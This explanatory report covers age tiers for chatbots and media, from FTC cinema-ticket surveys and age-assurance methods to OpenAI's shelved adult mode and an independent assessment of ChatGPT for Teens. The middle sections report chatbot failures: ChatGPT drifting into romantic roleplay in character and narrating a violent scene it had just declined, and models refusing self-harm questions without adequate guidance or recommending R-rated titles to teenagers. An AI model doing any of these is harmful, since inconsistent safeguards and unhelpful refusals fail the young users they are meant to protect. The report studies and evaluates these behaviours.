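An age tier only works if the system can estimate the user's age. A cinema cashier can look at the customer's face, but a chatbot usually has only the user's account and messages.

### Enforcement at the cinema door

American cinemas enforce the R rating voluntarily, and a cashier with a long queue may find it easier to sell a teenager without a parent a ticket than to refuse. Starting in 2000, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) measured how often sellers ignored ratings by sending unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to buy tickets, DVDs and video games rated for older customers. The table shows the share who succeeded in seven of the surveys. An M rating means a game may suit people aged 17 and over.

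| Survey | R-rated cinema tickets | R-rated DVDs | M-rated games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 46% | Not tested | 85% |
| 2001 | 48% | Not tested | 78% |
| 2003 | 36% | 81% | 69% |
| 2008 | 35% | About half | 20% |
| 2009 | 28% | 54% | 20% |
| 2010–11 | 33% | 38% | 13% |
| 2012 | 24% | 30% | 13% |

Ticket sales to underage shoppers fell by about half in twelve years, though not steadily. The 2012 survey covered 250 cinemas, according to TheWrap's *FTC Report*, so its result has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The FTC found that the rise between 2009 and 2010–11 was not statistically significant. Game shops were at first far worse than cinemas at turning away underage shoppers, but ended up better at it.

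The FTC (2008) reported large differences between cinema chains. National Amusements sold tickets to 13% of the teenagers and Kerasotes Theaters to 80%. By 2010–11 the figure for National Amusements was 45%, but the FTC made only 15 visits to the chain in the earlier survey and 11 in the later one, so much of the change could be chance. AMC's figures are more convincing evidence of a real change, falling from 20% in 2008 to 11% in 2010–11 and 5% in 2012.

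Much of the problem seems to have been that cashiers didn't check. The FTC found that only 48% of cinema cashiers asked the teenager's age in 2003. It also found that in 2012 Target refused to sell M-rated games in all 37 attempts but sold R-rated DVDs 51% of the time. A 15-year-old's age is no harder to judge when they are buying a DVD than when they are buying a game, so the shops were probably enforcing the rule on games more strictly.

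These figures leave out some ways around the rule. A teenager can buy a ticket for a PG film and walk into an R-rated one, or try again at another cinema. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 56% of the time (1 − 0.76³). The FTC also didn't measure how often cashiers turned away adults, but an adult can usually prove their age in seconds by showing a driving licence, and the cashier doesn't keep a copy.

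### Ways to establish a user's age

Age assurance is any method of establishing how old a user is. The simplest method is to ask. ChatGPT asks for an age at sign-up, but it never asked for proof in tests for *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. Asking collects very little personal data and works for everyone who tells the truth, but a fourteen-year-old who wants the adult tier can enter an earlier birth year. Few people have a reason to understate their age, so a claim to be 13 is better evidence than a claim to be 19.

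A developer can also predict age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belonged to someone under 18. The model uses the stated age, how long the account has existed, what times of day the person is active and how they use the service over time. OpenAI's help pages also list the general topics a user discusses as a signal.

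These signals are only loosely related to age. A middle-school teacher may ask about fractions every afternoon, and a seventeen-year-old may spend the evening debugging code. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had been placed in the teenage tier and worried about giving up privacy to get out. Users don't need to provide a document for age prediction, but the company has to analyse the habits of all its users, most of whom are adults.

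Adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for teenagers can ask for an identity check by an outside company, Persona. The company accepts a live selfie or an identity document, according to IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026). A selfie can separate most 12-year-olds from most 30-year-olds, but not a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. An identity document gives an exact date of birth, but a teenager might borrow an older brother's.

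Identity checks pose the greatest privacy risk, because they can connect a person's legal name to an account where they have discussed their health or marriage. Stolen documents are also hard to replace. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from an outside contractor that handled appeals over age decisions.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* also warns that smaller chatbot companies might be tempted to use data collected for age checks to sell more targeted advertising, because they have much less money than OpenAI. The European Data Protection Board holds that age assurance should be as unintrusive as possible.

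Parents usually know their children's ages, so parental settings could avoid most of these errors. In ChatGPT, however, both the parent and the teenager must agree to link their accounts, and the teenager can unlink them at any time. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky point to the record of social media, where they say most families got little benefit from such controls because they found them confusing or never turned them on.

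Parental settings can also reduce teenagers' privacy from their parents. An alert about suicidal messages could save a child's life, but it could put a child with a violent father in more danger. A developer needs some way to handle such cases before it treats the parent as the safe person to tell.

### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that ChatGPT would "treat adult users like adults" and allow erotica for those who had verified their age. OpenAI planned to launch this adult mode in December. It told Fortune (2025) that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 experience when OpenAI couldn't confidently confirm someone's age, and that adults could then prove theirs.

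The company missed the December date. In January 2026 its advisory board on wellbeing and AI unanimously opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by The Decoder. The Journal also reported that OpenAI's age prediction had classed about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would put some 12 million of them in the adult tier, although many would never ask for erotica. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* describes a second internal worry, that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, which better age prediction wouldn't fix.

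In early March OpenAI delayed adult mode again. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) reported that the company wanted to work first on higher priorities such as intelligence and personalisation. Later that month OpenAI told the Financial Times that the feature was on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from staff, investors and advisors.

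According to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, OpenAI also had trouble training models to write what it had previously trained them to avoid, and trouble reliably removing illegal material from the training data. It didn't yet have the age verification that the feature depended on. Android Authority reported that the company said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do. In September 2026 the project still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

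An error rate of 12% is half the rate at which cinemas sold R-rated tickets to teenagers in their best year. But a cashier's mistake lets a teenager into one film, whereas a misclassified account could give them explicit conversations every night until the system corrects the error. The rate for teenagers who lie about their age may also be higher than 12%. Stated age is one of the signals, so if OpenAI's figure included teenagers who gave their real age, they would have lowered the average.

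OpenAI could have made the 12% matter much less by requiring an identity check from everyone who turned on adult mode. Age prediction would then have decided only who got the ordinary adult version of ChatGPT. Many adults would have had to show their face or a document to read erotica, but those who didn't want it could have ignored the check.

### What the error rates mean for 1,000 accounts

Adults outnumber teenagers on most general chatbots, so a low error rate among adults can affect more people than a high one among minors. If *N* is the number of accounts, *m* the share that belong to minors, *e*ₘ the share of minors the system takes for adults and *e*ₐ the share of adults it takes for minors, then

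- minors given the adult tier = *N* × *m* × *e*ₘ
- adults given the teenage tier = *N* × (1 − *m*) × *e*ₐ

Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, roughly the proportion reported for ChatGPT. The system mistakes 12% of minors for adults, as OpenAI's reportedly did, and 5% of adults for minors. In a more cautious setting, it gives the adult tier only to accounts that look very likely to belong to adults. It then mistakes 4% of minors for adults and 20% of adults for minors. The 5%, 4% and 20% figures are invented.

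| | Original setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minors given the adult tier | 12 | 4 |
| Adults given the teenage tier | 45 | 180 |
| All accounts in the teenage tier | 133 | 276 |
| Adults as a share of the teenage tier | 34% | 65% |

The cautious setting moves eight more minors out of the adult tier but restricts 135 more adults, or about 17 adults for each minor. Under the rule used to set thresholds, it's worthwhile only if putting a minor in the adult tier is at least 17 times as bad as putting an adult in the teenage one. If it is only nine times as bad, the developer should keep the original setting.

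An identity check can change this result. Suppose two-thirds of the wrongly restricted adults prove their age and the rest don't bother or don't want to. The original setting then leaves 15 adults in the teenage tier and the cautious one leaves 60. The cautious setting now restricts 45 more adults to protect eight more minors, or between five and six adults per minor, so it is better at nine to one. However, it also makes 120 adults hand over a selfie or a document, compared with 30 under the original setting, and the calculation doesn't account for their privacy.

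The results also depend on who uses the product. If only 10 of the 1,000 accounts belonged to minors, the original setting would miss about one of them and restrict about 50 adults, who would make up 85% of the teenage tier. In a homework app with mostly teenage users, the same setting would miss more minors and restrict fewer adults, so the app could reasonably put everyone in the teenage tier until they proved they were adults.

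### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, users are placed in it automatically if they give an age in that range or if the system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI applies instructions, filters and settings based on its Under-18 Principles to these accounts, rather than using a separate model.

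Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the chatbot should no longer call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. Parents with linked accounts can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary said in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) that the aim was to make the chatbot safe even for families that didn't use the parental controls.

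The Youth AI Safety Institute published its assessment of ChatGPT on October 7. Its testers had sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, mostly from accounts with stated ages of 13 to 17. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and urged OpenAI to keep them off it until independent tests showed that the safeguards worked.

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, and it generally didn't provide self-harm methods or extreme diets. It was less consistent when a tester simply started acting like a partner. When asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered in character. It also told one tester that it wouldn't play a scene of a woman threatening herself with a gun, then began narrating it in the next sentence.

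The larger failure was in getting help to teenagers who seemed to be in trouble. Child psychiatrists picked out 201 prompts that needed a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. ChatGPT supplied one in 77% of cases before the launch and 74% after. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, although the share that encouraged the teenager to speak to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which needed them.

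To test the parental alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent. Testers then discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. Longer testing on two other accounts, over hundreds of prompts, produced four alerts. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

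OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which takes about three hours. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that, so the delay explains only some of the missing alerts. A parent who had just linked an account would still want to know about it.

### Accounts that stayed in the adult tier

In the part of the assessment most relevant to age tiers, testers posed as young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent ChatGPT about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, sometimes during school hours. Some said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, and in at least one case stated the user's age correctly, but none of the accounts moved to the teenage tier.

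According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said its system deliberately uses several signals to predict a user's age instead of accepting what the user says, and that this can take up to two weeks. OpenAI said users get some added protections in the meantime, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. The institute saw no change in the safeguards.

A seven-day test can't show that the accounts would never have switched, since OpenAI allows two weeks for the change. But two weeks is a long time for a thirteen-year-old to use the adult tier after stating their age. The delay also fits poorly with OpenAI's promise in January to default to a safer experience when it isn't confident about someone's age.

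OpenAI has some reason not to move a whole account to the teenage tier after a single message. That would often be a mistake, because an adult might be quoting a child, writing dialogue or sharing the account with a child. The system could instead apply the teenage tier to that conversation and decide about the account later. A novelist who was refused a violent scene as a result could start a new chat. Few adults would pretend to be 13 to get a stricter chatbot, so the developer can quickly accept a user's claim to be that age.

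The institute found no detectable difference between answers to accounts aged 13 and 17, as expected if both get the same tier. Parents could still mistake a reply that mentions their child's age for a sign that the teenage protections are on.

The assessment has other limits. The institute tested before and after the launch, so changes to the underlying model could explain some of the differences. It didn't calculate inter-rater agreement, and all its accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI said its own, larger dataset showed that under-18s saw more hotline information during the period. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) noted that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. This funding doesn't seem to have made it lenient.

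### The case for and against age checks

Opponents of age checks argue that the checks burden many adults to control a small number of teenagers, and often fail to control them. A determined teenager can use a parent's face or document, switch to a chatbot that doesn't check, or download an open model and run it at home without an account. Adults who lack a current identity document may lose access to material they are entitled to read. Others will avoid sensitive questions. A woman looking for advice on leaving an abusive husband might not ask if she thought the company could attach her name to the conversation.

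These are good reasons not to demand identification from everyone who uses a chatbot, but weaker reasons to reject age assurance altogether. A developer that has no idea who is asking has to choose one threshold for everybody, so it must either over-refuse adults to suit thirteen-year-olds or give children whatever adults can get. An adult who has proved their age once can receive franker answers, which was OpenAI's original argument for adult mode.

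A check doesn't have to catch everyone to be useful. In 2012, cinemas sold R-rated tickets to about a quarter of the unaccompanied teenagers who tried to buy them and turned away the rest. A fourteen-year-old who has to find an unfamiliar app or borrow a passport may give up. But the comparison depends on the check being about as quick and forgettable as a glance at a driving licence, and online checks often aren't.

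A developer can get closer to this by having the outside company report only whether the user is over 18, and delete the selfie or document afterwards. Users would still have to trust the company to do both. Another option is to record the child's age once on the phone or computer and have the device send each app only the age range. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 takes this approach, with ranges of under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. It relies on whoever sets up the device to enter the right age, so it works best for children whose parents set up their phones. The ranges would also let a chatbot treat a thirteen-year-old differently from a seventeen-year-old.

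The strictness of an age check should depend on the content it unlocks. A stated age is enough for a war story with some blood in it, because a mistake does little harm and a stricter check would inconvenience many adults. Predicting age from behaviour can catch some teenagers who lie, but adults must be able to correct a wrong prediction easily. Explicit sexual content justifies an identity check, since only the adults who want it need to go through one.

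## Checking that ratings are consistent

A developer also has to check whether its system applies the tiers consistently. This means checking whether two raters give the same scene the same tier, whether similar scenes get similar tiers regardless of who made or requested them, and whether the tiers match what the audience, or its parents, would choose. A ratings board can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. For example, raters who all think a kiss is worse than a stabbing will agree with each other, but many parents will object to their ratings.

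### Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of items that both raters put in the same tier. It misleads when most items belong in one tier, as is likely for a chatbot that gets mostly harmless requests. Suppose two raters sort 100 answers into four tiers. The rows show Rater A's choices and the columns show Rater B's.

| | Under 13 | 13 to 17 | Adult | Graphic | Total |
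|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 75 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 13 to 17 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Adult | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Graphic | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 80 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 100 |

The raters agree on 75 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 84 of the 100 answers, but someone who put every answer in the lowest tier without reading it would still agree with Rater A on 80. Of the 20 answers that Rater A placed higher, Rater B gave the same tier to only nine.

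Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.84, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned tiers at random in the same proportions as before. That is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.06² + 0.04², or about 0.66, so kappa is about 0.54. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the rater who didn't read anything scores 0.

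Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally, although confusing "Under 13" with "Graphic" is much worse than confusing it with "13 to 17". Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

κ_w = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average number of tiers between the two ratings, and *D*ₑ is the average expected by chance. In the table, 16 answers differ by one tier each, so *D*ₒ is 0.16. *D*ₑ is about 0.58, so weighted kappa is 0.72.

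A second pair of raters has the same totals and the same 84 matches. Of their 16 disagreements, four are between the two lowest tiers, six between "Under 13" and "Adult", and six between "Under 13" and "Graphic". Raw agreement is still 84% and ordinary kappa is still 0.54, even though a developer would much prefer the first pair. However, *D*ₒ rises to 0.34 and weighted kappa falls to 0.41.

Some researchers square the distances, which gives large errors more weight. This gives 0.86 for the first pair and 0.30 for the second, so anyone who publishes a weighted kappa should state which version they used. Both versions also count a rating that is too lenient the same as one that is too strict. A developer that considers an overly lenient rating nine times as bad needs to look at the table as well as the kappa.

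### Questionnaires instead of panels

CARA's pre-discussion ballots would be ideal data for this calculation. The Dutch system, Kijkwijzer, tries to give raters less to disagree about. Dutch broadcasters and distributors classify their own productions using a questionnaire written by experts on media and young people (Kijkwijzer, 2014). Trained coders answer questions about violence, fear, sex, discrimination, drugs and alcohol, and coarse language. Their answers on each subject produce a recommended age, and the highest age becomes the overall rating, according to Kijkwijzer's guidance for coders. Coders therefore report what a film contains and don't have to decide which ages it suits.

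NICAM, the institute that runs the system, tests its coders. In one test with three clips, 97% of coders rated the first clip correctly, but only 68% and 69% rated the other two correctly. Coders had trouble deciding what "often" meant in a short clip, so NICAM planned to use a whole production the next time. It didn't consider the test a sound basis for judging reliability. A chatbot developer faces the same difficulty with words like "frequent", since each reply is a short piece of a longer conversation.

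NICAM also checks a sample of real classifications. In 2018 it judged 93% of cinema ratings and 86% of television ratings correct. These are good results, though NICAM didn't adjust them for chance agreement. "Correct" means the coder answered as NICAM would have, so the figures don't show whether Dutch parents agree with the ratings.

An app developer fills in the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) questionnaire once, and the system generates a separate rating for each region. The same answers always produce the same ratings, but the developer often has a financial reason to understate what the app contains.

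The wording of the questions matters too. *QwenSafe* (Denipitiyage, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2026) compared Australian listings in Google's app store, which uses IARC, with those in Apple's, which has its own questionnaire. *The Sims FreePlay* was rated R18+ on Google's store for simulated gambling and in-game purchases. Apple rated it 15+ and listed sexual content, alcohol and tobacco, among other things. Netflix was 12+ on both stores, but Google's listing mentioned only in-app purchases, while Apple's mentioned realistic violence and profanity. A parent who compared only the ages would miss this difference.

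### Major studios and independents

*The Ratings Game* (Waguespack and Sorenson, 2011) investigated whether CARA treats similar films alike. It compared films with the same amount of sex, violence and other sensitive content, as scored by Kids-in-Mind, a website that describes films for parents. Films distributed by members of the Motion Picture Association received more lenient ratings than films from independents. So did films with well-connected producers and directors. Directors with a history of R-rated films received stricter ratings.

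*New Research Finds Bias in Hollywood's Parental Guidance Ratings for Movies* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2010) quotes Sorenson's estimate that a film with moderate sex and violence "might be twice as likely" to get an R if it had an independent distributor. In the researchers' sample, films rated PG or PG-13 earned 76% more than R-rated films.

The researchers suggest that powerful studios influence the board, that a good reputation makes a film seem milder, or that raters typecast directors. A more innocent possibility is that studios are better at cutting the few seconds that trigger an R. A second harsh expletive barely changes a film's total content score, but under CARA's rules it normally changes the rating. The study is therefore good evidence that results are unequal, but weaker evidence that favouritism is the cause.

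An AI developer can run a cleaner test by sending the same request twice and changing only the user's apparent name, employer or writing style. The severity score should stay the same, and the final answer should change only with the user's age tier or verified credential. Hiding the user's identity from the model that scores the request would also help. A film board can't easily hide a director's identity when the name is in the credits.

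### Official ratings and parents' judgments

For *A Validity Test of Movie, Television, and Video-Game Ratings*, Walsh and Gentile (2001) recruited 55 adults, 48 of them parents or grandparents and seven of them child development professionals. Panels of at least five people rated 276 films, 253 television programmes and 166 games. Each person rated alone, without knowing that the researchers would compare the results with the official ratings. The researchers averaged each panel's scores and converted them to a green light (suitable), a yellow light (caution) or a red light (not recommended) for each of three age groups.

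| Official rating | Age group judged | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, G | 3 to 7 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Film, PG | 8 to 12 | 63% | 29% | 8% |
| Film, PG-13 | 13 to 17 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| Film, R | 13 to 17 | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| Game, T (teen) | 13 to 17 | 43% | 39% | 18% |
| Television, TV-14 | 13 to 17 | 15% | 35% | 50% |

Walsh and Gentile conclude that the official ratings are too lenient, but for films this depends on how one counts yellow lights. They expected a valid system to earn a green light for every PG-13 film, but PG-13 is itself a warning to parents and means much the same as yellow. If only red lights count as rejections, the panels rejected 8% of PG-13 films. The case against TV-14 is much stronger, since the panels rejected half of those programmes for teenagers. Walsh and Gentile also write that parents "unanimously" agreed with the industries' adult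 ratings, but the panels gave 24% of R-rated films a green or yellow light for teenagers.

The panels weren't a random sample, and 35 of the 55 panelists had studied child development or worked with children. But in a separate random survey of 600 households, 87% of parents agreed with evaluations made by the same method.

The study also shows that similarly named ratings can mislead. For ages 8 to 12, the panels gave red lights to 8% of PG films and 38% of TV-PG programmes. A parent who assumed the two labels meant the same thing would often be wrong, so chatbot developers have reason to test a borrowed label before relying on it.

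In CARA's November 2025 survey of parents, 85% said the films they had seen in the past year had the right rating, according to the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026). Among the 220 who said they had seen a wrongly rated film, 72% complained that a rating was too soft and 12% that one was too harsh.

Parents in the survey also rated 16 imaginary films on a scale from 1 to 100, on which PG ran from 10 to 36 and PG-13 from 37 to 63. A film with no nudity scored 33 on average, one with a nude painting 39, and one with brief nudity 52. Brief nudity therefore fell in the middle of PG-13, where CARA's criteria also allow it. Parents were stricter than CARA about the "F-word". Only 43% thought a film containing it could be PG-13, while CARA usually permits one use. The question didn't specify how many times the film used the word, so some parents may have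 imagined more than one.

An average can hide a lot of disagreement. A score of 52 could mean that nearly all parents chose PG-13, or that half chose PG and half chose R. Iowa State University's *Parents prefer media content ratings system in national study* reports a 2011 survey in which only 5% to 6% of parents said ratings were always accurate. Gentile argued that if parents don't agree on the right age for different content, age-based ratings "must, by necessity, be invalid".

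A tier doesn't have to suit every family to be useful. One that suits four families in five is useful if the fifth can change the setting. But disagreement among parents limits how accurate any tier can be. If they split 60 to 40 over a scene, even the best possible rating will be wrong for 40% of them. Training the raters more won't help with that, though a content descriptor might.

### How chatbots respond to age cues

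A consistent chatbot should also recognise the same audience from different clues. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) tested 13 models on 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask. They asked each question in three ways. The first gave no sign of the user's age, as in "Is it okay to lie if it makes someone happy?" The second implied that the user was a child, here by mentioning a school friend's funny drawing. The third used the original question but told the model in its instructions that the user was aged 7 to 11. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 on criteria such as safe content, suitable language and sensible limits.

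Every model improved at each step. The average score rose by 0.89 points when the question implied a child, and by another 0.78 when the instructions stated the age. With a stated age, every model scored above 3.8 and the best reached 4.98.

The low scores without a cue aren't really errors, because an adult could ask the same question and should get an adult's answer. It is more worrying that the models adapted only about half as much when given good evidence that a child was writing as when told so directly. A developer that already knows a user's age tier should therefore pass it to the model explicitly.

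Counting refusals alone would miss some problems with the answers. On self-harm, 83.8% of responses refused without giving adequate guidance, which does little to help a distressed nine-year-old. Of 65 responses to children who might be suffering harm from a parent or relative, about a quarter recommended turning to an unsuitable parent or family member. In longer simulated conversations, quality fell by as much as 0.96 points.

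The scores depend on one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers chose it from seven candidates for its consistency, valid output and low cost. It was the harshest of the seven. It agreed moderately to strongly with the others on 100 test cases, but agreement among AI judges isn't evidence that parents would give the same scores. Two reviewers with psychology training approved the questions and criteria.

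In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) told six models that the user was a teenager, keeping this age cue the same while varying the request. They made 43 requests related to substance use or sex, such as how to mix an Aperol spritz, and 75 ordinary requests for film and television recommendations. Qwen3.5-27B answered none of the first group inappropriately but 80% of the second, often because it recommended titles rated R or TV-MA. The gap was 54 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, 48 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15 for Gemini 3 Flash.

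Next, the researchers changed one word in each recommendation request, so that "engaging TV series" became "explicit TV series" or "naughty TV series". Inappropriate answers fell by 15 to 57 points in five of the six models, mainly because the models refused more often, though the drop for Claude Haiku 4.5 wasn't statistically significant. In Gemini 3 Flash, inappropriate answers rose by 57 to 60 points. Most of the models were therefore more careful when a teenager asked for something explicit than when a teenager asked for a film for a cosy evening.

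To find out why, the researchers took two open models and copied the internal activity at the changed word from one version of a request to the other. Copying it in the early layers, which mostly process the meanings of words and short phrases, shifted the answers in both directions. This suggests the answers depended partly on alarming words rather than on what a teenager should watch. The pattern held in one smaller model when the researchers replaced "teen" with "child", a specific age or a school year.

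The word swap is an imperfect test, because a request for an explicit series is a different request. Some borderline judgments are also debatable. Three AI judges agreed 85.3% of the time on a set of Qwen's answers, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.69. And "teen" includes 17-year-olds, who can see an R-rated film without a parent. Still, this failure should be one of the easiest to fix, because most of these titles already have an official rating that the chatbot could look up before recommending them.

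### Finding descriptors in apps

Software could also check an app's descriptors, since developers may leave some out. Denipitiyage and colleagues built QwenSafe to predict which of Apple's 12 descriptors apply to an app from its description and screenshots. They trained it on 2,340 popular apps, treating the developers' declarations as correct, and tested it on 981 others.

On average, QwenSafe found 51% of the declared descriptors, compared with 50% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 24% for QwenSafe's base model. QwenSafe found 74% of contests but only 25% of real-money gambling. Some of the missed content may not have appeared in the screenshots.

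QwenSafe had more difficulty judging severity. Apple divides nine of the descriptors into mild and strong, and QwenSafe found 34% of the mild cases and 55% of the strong ones. Only 27% of its "strong" labels were correct. A system with those error rates couldn't reliably separate two neighbouring tiers.

The paper also reports that when QwenSafe said a descriptor didn't apply, it was right 93% of the time. This more flattering figure is misleading in the same way as raw agreement. The results imply that only about 6% of the test apps had real-money gambling, so a program that never reported any would be right about 94% of the time, compared with 95% for QwenSafe.

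QwenSafe also flagged undeclared content in 9.4% of the test apps, including 21 that Apple listed as suitable from age four. Some developers probably did omit content from their declarations. Walsh and Gentile cite an earlier study in which about eight in ten television programmes with violence or sex lacked the matching descriptor. But QwenSafe misses half of the declared content and often gets severity wrong, so its flags aren't enough to show which declarations are inaccurate. They would be more useful for choosing which apps a person should check.

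### The same films in nine countries

In *The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings*, Leenders and Eliashberg (2011) compared ratings of mostly Hollywood films released between 1996 and 2000. They converted each rating to the minimum recommended age for watching without a parent, then compared each country's ratings with US ratings for the films the two countries had in common.

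| Country | Films in common | Average age in the US | Average age in the other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 93 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| Italy | 26 | 14.5 | 2.7 |
| Spain | 122 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| Hong Kong | 73 | 14.6 | 10.4 |
| Sweden | 107 | 14.2 | 10.6 |
| Germany | 136 | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| United Kingdom | 135 | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| Australia | 156 | 13.9 | 13.1 |

Part of the difference comes from the scales. France's lowest tier was open to everyone and its next began at 12, while the researchers counted an American PG as 10. If both boards thought a film was fine for ten-year-olds but a little strong for small children, it would count as 10 in the United States and might count as 0 in France. The scales can't explain the whole 12-year gap, however, because an American average of 14 means most of the films were rated PG-13 or R.

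The French figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports that 66% of films are open to all ages, but if the other 34% had a minimum age of at least 12, the average minimum age would be at least 4, not 1.6. France is much more lenient than the United States by either figure.

Leenders and Eliashberg found that boards with experts in fields such as psychology gave age ratings about eight years lower, after adjusting for content, culture and other features of the boards. But only France and Italy had experts on their boards, so the difference could be due to something else about those two countries. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer should hire psychologists.

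### Errors and differences in values

Countries differ in more than how strict their ratings are overall. Australia was more lenient than the United States about the monster film *Godzilla* but stricter about the romantic comedy *My Best Friend's Wedding*. *Godzilla* had a recommended age of 13 in the United States, 10 in Australia and 11 in Sweden. *My Best Friend's Wedding* had a recommended age of 13 in the United States and 15 in Australia, and was open to everyone in Sweden.

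Price, Palsson and Gentile (2014) found a broader pattern of this kind in ratings of more than 1,000 films. Among English-speaking countries, the United States gave the most weight to profanity and the least to violence. Among all the countries, the United States and Asian countries gave the most weight to sex, while Scandinavian countries gave the least weight to sex and the most to violence.

Differences like these reflect national values only if the public shares the board's priorities. American parents do seem to share its concern about sex. In CARA's 2025 survey, an average of 59% were very or extremely concerned about the types of sexual content it listed, compared with 45% for violence and 34% for profanity. The low figure for profanity suggests that the American emphasis on it is more a habit of the board, although the average depends on which words the survey included.

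Some disagreements are about facts. A board can be wrong about whether violent films make children more aggressive, even if the whole country agrees with it, whereas whether a ten-year-old should see a naked body is largely a question of values. Price and colleagues call the American approach puzzling because, of the three kinds of content, violence has the strongest evidence of harm to children.

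When two trained raters apply the same criteria to the same scene and reach different tiers, at least one has made an error or the criteria are too vague. A rating that changes because of a studio's size or an irrelevant word is also an error. Language should not change the result either. When Arif and colleagues translated their questions without age cues into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu, the models scored significantly lower in Urdu than in the other languages or English, which means an unintended lower standard for children who speak Urdu.

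The researchers told the models that a child lived in China, India, Nigeria or Pakistan. They scored the answers partly on local expectations about family and seeking help, so a model could lose points for giving the same answer everywhere. Every model scored highest for Nigeria, and most scored lowest for Pakistan or India. The researchers compiled the local rules themselves, so a developer should check them with parents in each country before adopting them.

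A developer can allow for countries' different values by keeping the same severity scores everywhere and varying each category's threshold by country. The thresholds should depend on the country or the family's own settings, not the language of the conversation, so a Swedish teenager practising English with a chatbot would keep the Swedish limits.

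## Ratings creep and drift in model behaviour

A ratings board can be consistent within a year and still change its standards over a decade. Ratings creep is a gradual change in what a tier allows while its name stays the same. A mother who watched PG-13 films as a teenager in 1990 may let her son see one today because she remembers what the label meant then. An AI system's limits can change much faster because developers replace or update their models every few months.

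### Stronger films with the same rating

Thompson and Yokota (2004), in *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films*, compared CARA's ratings of films from 1992 to 2003 with content scores from two review websites for parents. Films with the same rating had stronger content by the end of the period, and they concluded that CARA had become more lenient. The comparison depends on the websites' standards staying constant. Reviewers becoming stricter would create the appearance of creep, while reviewers getting used to stronger films, as CARA may have done, would hide some of it.

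Leone and Barowski (2011), in *MPAA Ratings Creep*, studied only PG-13 films and found a rise in violence but not in sex, nudity or strong language. The wording of the rules may explain part of the difference. CARA can count harsh expletives, but its violence criteria mostly limit how realistic and extreme the violence is, so a PG-13 film can add shootings as long as it shows little blood.

Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues (2013) covered a much longer period in *Gun Violence Trends in Movies*. They sampled 945 films, half of the 30 top-grossing films from each year between 1950 and 2012. Violence had more than doubled since 1950, and gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985, the first full year of that rating. Since 2009, PG-13 films had contained at least as much gun violence as R-rated ones.

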